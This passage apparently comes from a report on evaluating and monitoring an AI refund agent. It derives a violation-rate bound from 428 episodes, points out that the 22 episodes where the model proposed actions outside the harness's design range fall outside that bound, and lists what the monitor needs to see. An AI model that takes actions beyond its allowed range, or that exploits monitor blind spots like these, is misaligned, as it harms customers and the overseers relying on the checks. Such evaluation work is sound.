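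If those 428 episodes were independent and similar, the record with full information would imply a violation rate below about 0.7% at 95% confidence. But the count excludes the 22 of 450 episodes in which the model proposed something outside the range the harness was designed for. So the bound doesn't cover those proposals, which a relying party might worry about most.

The refund agent's monitor should receive at least the order's purchase date and delivery status along with the refund amount. Damage claims would also require the customer's photo and someone who can tell whether the kettle in it is broken.
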